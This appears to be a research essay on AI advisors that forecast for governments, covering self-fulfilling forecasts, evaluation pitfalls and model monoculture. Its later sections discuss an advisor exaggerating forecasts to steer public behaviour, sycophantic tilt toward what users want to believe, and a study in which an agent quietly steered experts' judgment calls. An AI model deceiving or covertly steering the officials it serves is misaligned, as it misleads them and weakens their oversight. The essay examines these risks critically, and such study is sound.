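Central banks also make statements, known as forward guidance, about their own future decisions. Campbell and colleagues distinguish two kinds. "Delphic" guidance, named after the oracle at Delphi, is a forecast of the economy and of what the bank will probably do. "Odyssean" guidance is a promise about what the bank will do. It is named after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't follow the Sirens.

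Forecasts and promises are often hard to tell apart. In January 2012, with its interest rate near zero, the Federal Reserve announced that it expected to keep the rate exceptionally low until at least late 2014. A company that read this as a forecast had a reason to put off building a factory, because it implied that the economy would stay weak for almost three years. But the same company had a reason to borrow and build if it read the announcement as a promise to keep rates low even after a recovery. An advisor therefore can't predict from the words alone how people will react.

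A promise may also be hard to keep, for the same reason that the government on the flood plain had trouble refusing to build the dam. Once the recovery arrives, low rates have already had their effect, and the bank will want to raise them to control inflation. Charles Evans, one of Campbell's co-authors, proposed that the bank promise to keep its rate near zero only until unemployment fell below 7 percent or expected inflation rose above 3 percent. People would then know what conditions would end the low rates, and the bank would not have to predict the date.

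The evidence on promises is mixed. *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis* (Campbell, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) estimated that from late 2011 the Federal Reserve's promises raised economic activity and moved inflation closer to its target. It also found that in the years just after the 2008 crisis, following a policy rule would have worked better than the Fed's guidance.

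The Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) found that people easily hear a forecast as a promise. During the pandemic it indicated that it would probably not raise interest rates until 2024, as long as the economy developed as it expected. It began raising them in May 2022, as investingLive's *RBA November meeting minutes* (2022) recalls. In its own review, the RBA acknowledged the extensive criticism that followed. ifa's *RBA revises approach to forward guidance on interest rates* quotes its explanation that people often heard a promise, "with the statements about conditionality being downplayed". The bank thought a vaguer date or a shorter horizon would have been better. According to Broker Daily, its board also decided not to publish forecasts of its own interest rate.

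In June 2026, Warsh went further, removing forward guidance from the Federal Reserve's statement and submitting no forecasts of his own. He has long argued that guidance ties policymakers to a path even when the data change. At the press conference, he said that market prices are probably the most important information central bankers have, and that they become useless if they only reflect what the bank has said. Many of his colleagues disagree. Saphir reports that they think openness helps investors understand the bank and makes policy more effective. Warsh has set up a group to review the question.

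Warsh's argument about market prices applies particularly to an AI advisor. If investors follow the advisor's published forecasts, and it then uses market prices to make its next forecast, it may mistake the effect of its own forecasts for independent support. It should therefore tell officials which of its sources may already reflect its earlier forecasts.

An AI advisor also can't make promises for the government. When its forecast depends on future policy, it should say whether the government has committed to that policy or the advisor merely expects it. Like Evans, it should also say what would lead the government to change course. Otherwise officials may mistake the advisor's guess about their own future decisions for a plan that someone else has already approved.

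### The UK government's AI scenarios

Scenarios are looser than conditional forecasts. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures to help officials test their policies. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and few jobs disappear. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at almost all intellectual tasks, and systems that don't act as intended pose severe risks.

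The scenarios combine different answers to six questions, such as how fast AI will improve and how widely people will use it. For the first set, drawn up in 2023, the office started with five questions and two extreme answers to each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts chose the five most varied and informative. The office used the same general method for the new set.

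This is a good way to find weaknesses in a policy. A retraining program that works in "Slow Burn" might fail in "Transformation Economy", where AI replaces workers in most tasks. But the experts chose the scenarios for variety, so officials shouldn't treat the five as equally likely, or prefer one policy to another just because it does better in three of them. The office gives no probabilities, and they would be hard to add because it expects the real future to contain elements of several scenarios.

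The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new. Like Imperial College's projection of deaths if nobody reacted to COVID-19, this gives officials a common starting point. Officials still have to work out how people would respond to each policy, and the scenarios don't include what other departments might do. For example, the labor ministry could test its retraining program without allowing for an automation tax that the finance ministry was testing against the same scenario.

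### A model advisory note

The hospital example shows how these lessons fit together. The chance of overflow after an announcement of $q$ is $0.8 - 0.6q$, so the self-consistent forecast is 50 percent. Suppose ministers can also postpone planned operations to free beds, which halves the chance of overflow at any level of public caution. If they did this every winter, people might come to rely on the extra beds and react only half as strongly to warnings. An AI advisor could send ministers the following note.

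> If you publish a warning and take no other measure, the chance that hospitals overflow this winter is 50 percent, allowing for the care people are likely to take after hearing that figure. If we knew exactly how strongly people would react, the correct forecast would lie between 42 percent (strong reaction) and 62 percent (weak reaction). If you publish the 50 percent figure, the range to plan for is 35 to 65 percent. With no warning and no measure, the chance is 80 percent. With a warning and operations postponed this winter only, it is 31 percent (28 to 35). With a warning and operations postponed every winter, it is 35 percent (33 to 37) once people rely on the extra beds, but we have little evidence on how quickly this would happen. These are estimates of what each option would cause, not averages from past winters, when ministers postponed operations mainly because hospitals were already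 under strain. We assume that the virus spreads as it did last winter at any given level of social contact, that the number of staffed beds stays the same unless you postpone operations, and that each 10 points of announced risk lowers the actual risk by 3 to 9 points when operations go ahead, with 6 as our best estimate. Visits to bars and restaurants should fall by about 20 percent within two weeks of the warning. If they fall by less than 10 percent, people are reacting weakly and the chance of overflow is probably close to 65 percent. If visits fall as expected but admissions keep rising faster than forecast, the virus has probably changed and none of these figures should be used.

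The ranges come from recalculating the self-consistent forecast for each option, with the 0.6 in the response function changed to 0.9 for a strong reaction and 0.3 for a weak one.

The range is wider once the ministry has published 50 percent. A weak reaction leaves the chance at 65 percent, and a strong one lowers it to 35 percent. Hospital managers need this wider range to plan beds. If strong and weak reactions are equally likely, 50 percent is still the best single forecast, because the average coefficient is then 0.6.

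Postponing operations halves the chance of overflow at any given level of caution, but the forecast falls from 50 percent to 31 percent rather than 25, because people take less care when the ministry announces a lower risk. An advisor who halved the original forecast would overstate the benefit of postponing.

Ministers should also be careful when they turn the note into a rule, because no single forecast may be correct. If they agree to postpone operations whenever the published chance is above 40 percent, publishing 50 percent would trigger the postponement and bring the chance below 40 percent. Publishing a figure below 40 percent would mean operations go ahead, and the chance would again be higher than the forecast. Ministers can avoid this by basing the rule on the forecast for issuing only a warning, and publishing the forecast for the option they have chosen.

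The indicators at the end matter because a single winter can't show that a 50 percent forecast was wrong, whether the hospitals overflow or cope. Visits to bars and restaurants give officials an earlier check on the part of the forecast most likely to fail. The figures for visits are invented, like the rest of the example. A real advisor would have to estimate them from earlier warnings or, if there had been none, say that the ranges were largely guesswork.

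### Are such notes too complex?

A busy minister might reasonably object that the note contains too many numbers. Australia's experience supports this objection, because the RBA stated its conditions and people still heard a promise. The FRED Blog's *FOMC Summary of Economic Projections, September 2025* (2025) stresses that the Federal Reserve's projections are neither a plan nor a decision, but a journalist at Warsh's press conference pointed out that markets had taken the dots as guidance. Even two numbers can confuse people. In the election-forecast experiment, many people mixed up vote share and chance of winning.

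These examples mostly concern the public and investors, who often see a forecast in a headline. Ministers have staff who can read a page of conditions and ask questions about it. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used its earlier AI scenarios widely and still ask for them regularly. This is modest evidence, because the office is describing its own work and officials can use a document they misunderstand. There seems to be little direct evidence on whether ministers make better decisions with conditional forecasts than with a single number.

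Researchers could fairly easily test whether the full note helps officials. They could give some officials the full note and others only the 50 percent figure, then ask both groups what would happen if the ministry postponed operations or if people ignored the warning. If officials with the full note did no better, the advisor should shorten it.

Until someone runs such a test, the objection is a good reason to leave out detail, but not to leave out the conditions. For the government that acts above one half, the simpler alternative is a single number that is certain to be wrong. The RBA mainly regretted giving a specific date too far ahead, and it decided to keep its future guidance conditional. Part of the problem may have been that readers could easily separate the date from the conditions. A forecast and its conditions are harder to separate when they are in the same short sentence, as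 in "50 percent if you publish a warning and take no other measure".

The ministry should publish one figure, for the option it has chosen, and make the rest available to anyone who wants it. The advisor's estimate of how people react is based on warnings with one main number, and nobody knows how they would react to four. If newspapers led with the 80 percent, people might take that as the warning, and the chance of overflow would then fall to 32 percent. Officials should also assume that the full note may leak. Depositors acted on Senator Schumer's letter about IndyMac even though he had addressed it to regulators.

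An AI advisor's full note can be shorter than a human advisor's, because officials can ask the AI for any detail they need. If an official asks for just one number, the AI should give the forecast for the option the official plans to choose, name that option in the same sentence, and add the forecast for the main alternative. For example, "Fifty percent with a warning alone, 31 percent if you also postpone operations" takes a few seconds to read and is enough to compare the two options.

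## How can the harm be limited once the advice is in use?

Judging AI advisors by comparing their forecasts with what happened can favor a harmful advisor over a useful one. A warning looks wrong if people heed it and prevent the outcome, while a forecast looks right even if it caused the outcome it predicted.

### Accurate models that harm patients

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital reserves it for the patients likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows. Patients with fast-growing tumors usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients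 would have benefited from it.

Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumors and 100 with slower-growing ones, and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumors. Researchers often grade models that predict survival by AUC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumors | Survivors, fast-growing tumors | AUC |
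|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, yet the model's AUC rises. Conversely, if a hospital that had never offered radiotherapy used the same model to start treating fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients would survive and the AUC would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. An administrator who looked only at the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

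Calibration can mislead too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A model that is calibrated both before and after it is put into use has therefore not improved any patient's outcome. Their results assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, and that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient. They also apply only to forecasts that don't specify the treatment. A model that gave each patient's chances with and without radiotherapy could stay calibrated and still be useful.

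### What to record

Grading forecasts fairly depends on records that officials make at the time. Suppose ministers receive the advisory note from the hospital example, publish a warning and postpone operations, and the hospitals cope. The outcome should be compared with the 31 percent forecast for that option. But if the files contain only the 80 percent forecast for doing nothing, an evaluator will count a false alarm.

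A health ministry that uses AI forecasts to decide whether to postpone operations should keep the forecast for every option, including those it rejected. It should also record who saw which figures and when, what officials did, and why. If ministers let operations go ahead only in regions with spare beds, the forecasts for not postponing will look too pessimistic, because they will be checked only against the regions best able to cope.

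Before reading the advice, officials could write down what they plan to do. Comparing that plan with their final decision would give a rough idea of what the advice changed. It would also help to record what they investigated themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that more informative advice can lead to worse decisions, because people stop looking for information before the advice is good enough to replace what they would have found.

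Even a perfect record can't show what would have happened if ministers had done nothing. For that, the ministry needs a comparison group.

### Introducing the advisor in stages

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomized trial the best test of a medical model. Researchers randomly choose which doctors get the model, then compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. A health ministry could test an AI advisor the same way by giving its advice to randomly chosen regional offices. The comparison would include the effects of officials misreading the advice and of the public reacting to it, without anyone needing to know the response function.

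A country may have too few regions for this. Suppose hospitals overflow in about half of all regions, and 20 regions out of 40 get the advisor. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{20} + \frac{0.25}{20}} \approx 0.16,$$

so the advisor would have to reduce overflows by about 30 percentage points before the ministry could confidently rule out luck. Regions also affect one another. If a warning in one region makes the national news, people elsewhere become careful too, and the trial understates the effect. For a national interest rate, there is no comparison group at all.

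The ministry can also introduce the advisor in a few regions at a time, in random order. The regions still waiting serve as the comparison group, and a bad advisor does limited damage before someone stops it. But the comparison ends when the last region joins, and the ministry can't learn from the early stages what happens when every region follows the same advice.

### Policies that allow for a wrong guess

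Ministers can also choose policies that work fairly well even if the advisor has misjudged how people will react. Suppose an overflow costs \$100 million and postponing operations costs \$20 million. The ministry could issue only a warning, issue a warning and postpone operations immediately, or issue a warning and postpone operations later if visits to bars and restaurants barely fall. Suppose postponing immediately halves the chance of overflow and postponing later cuts it by 40 percent. If the ministry publishes a forecast of 31 percent when it postpones immediately and 50 percent otherwise, the expected costs are as follows.

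| Expected cost, millions of dollars | Weak reaction | Expected reaction | Strong reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Warning, postpone immediately | 55 | 51 | 46 |
| Warning, postpone only if visits barely fall | 59 | 50 | 35 |

Each of the first two policies can cost at least \$10 million more than the best choice, while the third never costs more than \$4 million extra. However, people may notice that the ministry frees beds whenever they ignore a warning, which would give them less reason to follow the next one, much as families built on the flood plain because they expected a dam.

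The third policy also depends on monitoring the right behavior. Bar visits can fall because of cold weather rather than a warning, so the ministry should compare them with visits in places that have similar weather but no warning. Some reactions take years to do harm. Someone who monitored only growth after an optimistic IMF forecast would have been reassured at first, because the slowdown came later. Private borrowing would have been a better early indicator.

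According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, US and European medical regulators recommend monitoring AI models after release, but mostly for predictive performance. Monitoring treatments and patient outcomes would be more informative, though if outcomes change after a model is introduced, other changes in care may be part of the reason.

### Retraining on the advisor's own effects

If the hospital retrains its radiotherapy model, the new model will predict that 20 percent of patients with fast-growing tumors survive. That prediction is accurate as long as the hospital doesn't treat them, and it makes treating them look even less worthwhile.

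*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar example with ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital might reserve the machine for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival, and a model might predict a lower chance for people who have had stem-cell transplants. Without the machine, more of them may die, which would seem to confirm the forecast. The hospital also wouldn't find out if ECMO later improved enough to save them.

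Developers should therefore retrain a model only if they have a record of which decisions it influenced. They can then estimate survival separately with and without treatment. But if no patient below the cutoff gets the machine, the record contains no evidence of whether the machine would help them. Doctors would have to treat some of these patients anyway, ideally chosen at random, which is easier to defend when they don't know whether the treatment helps.

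A government advisor's influence is harder to record because it spreads into news reports, market prices and other forecasters' work. Developers can label the decisions of officials who received the advice, but not the decisions of everyone who heard about it.

### When many governments use similar advisors

A ministry might try to protect itself by consulting several AI systems. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If $n$ forecasts have errors of equal size and each pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as accurate as the average of

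$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.8, three advisors are worth about 1.15 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth only 1.25.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Correlations this high can arise even when forecasters share no mistakes, because each error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, so it includes luck that no forecaster could predict. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a 50% chance of happening, and each misses the true probability by an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The shared luck has a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's own error has a variance of 0.04, so their measured errors have a correlation of $0.25/0.29$,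 or 0.86.

Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how the researcher expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions the researcher chooses.

In an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election, five models from three companies overwhelmingly told imaginary voters with left-leaning views to support the Japanese Communist Party, according to Stanford APARC, a research center on the Asia-Pacific. The researchers think the information the models could find may have mattered as much as their training. If so, a ministry that buys advice from several companies may still get the same advice from each, and it should also check that its advisors use different sources.

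Language models may also share economic preferences. *Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) found that they strongly favored low unemployment and low inequality, even when asked about monetary policy.

Shared advice can also make reactions stronger. Suppose each state-owned company that follows the same advisor steepens the response function by 0.08. With five companies, the slope has a magnitude of 0.4, and repeated corrections to the forecast settle quickly. With fifteen, the magnitude is 1.2, and the corrections no longer settle.

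A single decision-maker has little reason to avoid an advisor that everyone else uses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can seem best to each person who uses it but leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgments would. A ministry that chose a less accurate advisor for the sake of variety would alone suffer from the worse advice, while everyone shared the benefit. A central office could instead assign different advisors to different ministries, which would also make it easier to compare their results.

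### Should an advisor choose a forecast for its effect?

In the hospital example, announcing an 80 percent chance of overflow instead of the honest 50 percent lowers the actual chance to 32 percent. This is a reason to exaggerate in an emergency that is unlikely to be repeated.

But the exaggeration works only if people believe it. Suppose they learn that an announced 80 percent really means 32 percent, and react as they would to an honest 32 percent. The chance of overflow is then $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.32$, or about 61 percent, which is higher than it would be with an honest forecast that people trusted. Honest forecasts would also lose some of their effect, because people would discount those too. An AI advisor serves many officials over many years, so its users would have to wonder which of its forecasts were exaggerated.

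*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) identifies another harm, using a model in which an AI is designed both to be accurate and to improve the perceived welfare of the person it advises. Its advice therefore tilts toward what that person would like to believe. People who expect this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but they still learn less because the advice varies less with the facts. People who don't expect it mistake the tilt for information, and their beliefs can become more polarized.

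The model is about political advice to individuals, but a ministry's forecasts can lose information in the same way if it exaggerates. If it announces 80 percent in both moderate and severe winters, even people who know it exaggerates can't tell which kind of winter is coming.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in experiments that talking to an AI made people's choices less polarized and improved their accuracy on tasks with a right answer. One possible reason is that people took into account that the AI might be flattering them.

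Adjusting a forecast is easier to defend when it gives people more accurate beliefs. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) tested, on 69 participants, advice that deliberately erred in the opposite direction to a second AI's error. Participants' final forecasts were more accurate than with unadjusted advice, but some error remained, partly because they gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. This adjustment requires knowing what other advice people will hear, and it can backfire if the other advisor adjusts its forecasts in response.

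A ministry that wants people to be more careful can truthfully emphasize that the chance of overflow is 80 percent if nobody takes care. This may frighten people almost as much as exaggerating the risk would. Ministers should decide which true figure to emphasize, because they are responsible for the effect.

Sometimes an advisor could honestly give more than one forecast. For the bank whose depositors watch one another, a forecast of certain survival or of certain failure would prove correct if published. If the advisor refused to consider the consequences, some accident of its training would decide which forecast it gave, so it still wouldn't be neutral. It should tell officials privately that either outcome could happen.

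Officials can then try to change how depositors react. Suppose a deposit guarantee would prevent 70 percent of the failures that each level of fear would otherwise cause. The response function becomes

$$R(q) = 0.3\,(3q^2 - 2q^3),$$

and the only self-consistent forecast is that the bank will survive. The advisor can then announce it without having to choose between outcomes. Guarantees can also encourage banks to take more risks, so ministers still have to weigh the costs.

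Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, also wants policymakers to make the final judgment. AI should help them explore several possible futures rather than give them a single prediction, which can fulfill itself. This safeguard works only if policymakers notice when the advisor is making the judgment for them.

### Do officials notice the advisor's influence?

A randomized experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, suggests that they may not. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to evaluate an advisory program for an imaginary farming cooperative, with help from an AI agent. The analysts had to make four judgment calls, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and then recommend expanding or ending the program. For each decision, a coin flip determined which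 of two defensible options the agent favored. The agent argued honestly for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

The analysts chose the agent's option in 86 percent of the judgment calls, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The agent's preference had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, about 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one. An advisor can therefore influence a policy through technical choices, even if officials pay little attention to what it recommends.

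When the analysts explained their decisions, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A ministry therefore can't measure an advisor's influence by asking officials about it.

The study has some weaknesses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, points out that the stakes were low and the task was fairly neutral politically. Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. A minister with strong views might also be harder to influence.

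Experience may be more useful for catching errors than for resisting this kind of influence. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that experts checked an AI agent's work more often, while people who delegated more were more likely to submit invalid solutions. In the Anthropic study, neither experience nor expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026). Banning the agent would also have had a drawback, since the report says 55 percent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6 percent of those done with it.

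The researchers suggest that agents present the best arguments for both options, or ask for the user's view first. Asking first may not be enough, because analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed than if it agreed. But asking would at least leave a record of the switch. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) recommends instructing the agent to point out each judgment call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

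The risk is greater if many departments use the same model. If all 20 departments in a government asked an agent with the same preference, about 17 would choose its option. Someone who thought the departments had decided independently would see strong agreement, since 20 flips of a fair coin would give 17 or more heads only about once in 800 tries.

Lasser suggests making such preferences public by letting citizens vote on parts of a government's system prompt, the standing instructions its AI systems receive. A vote would give the preferences some democratic authority, but Lasser warns that it could make decisions too uniform. Companies can also build preferences into a model during training, where voters can't see them.

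Ministries can test their AI advisors for some hidden preferences themselves. Egorov and Sonin show that separately varying a user's stated political preferences and prior beliefs can reveal how strongly an AI's advice responds to the facts, even if the tester can't change the facts. A ministry could ask its advisor the same question as if from ministers of different parties and see whether the forecast changes.

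That test would miss a preference the advisor shows to everyone. The ministry could find out how much such a preference could matter by giving two teams the same data and instructing their agents to favor opposite options on each judgment call. If the teams reach different recommendations, the policy depends on choices that can't be settled with the data, and ministers should make those choices themselves.
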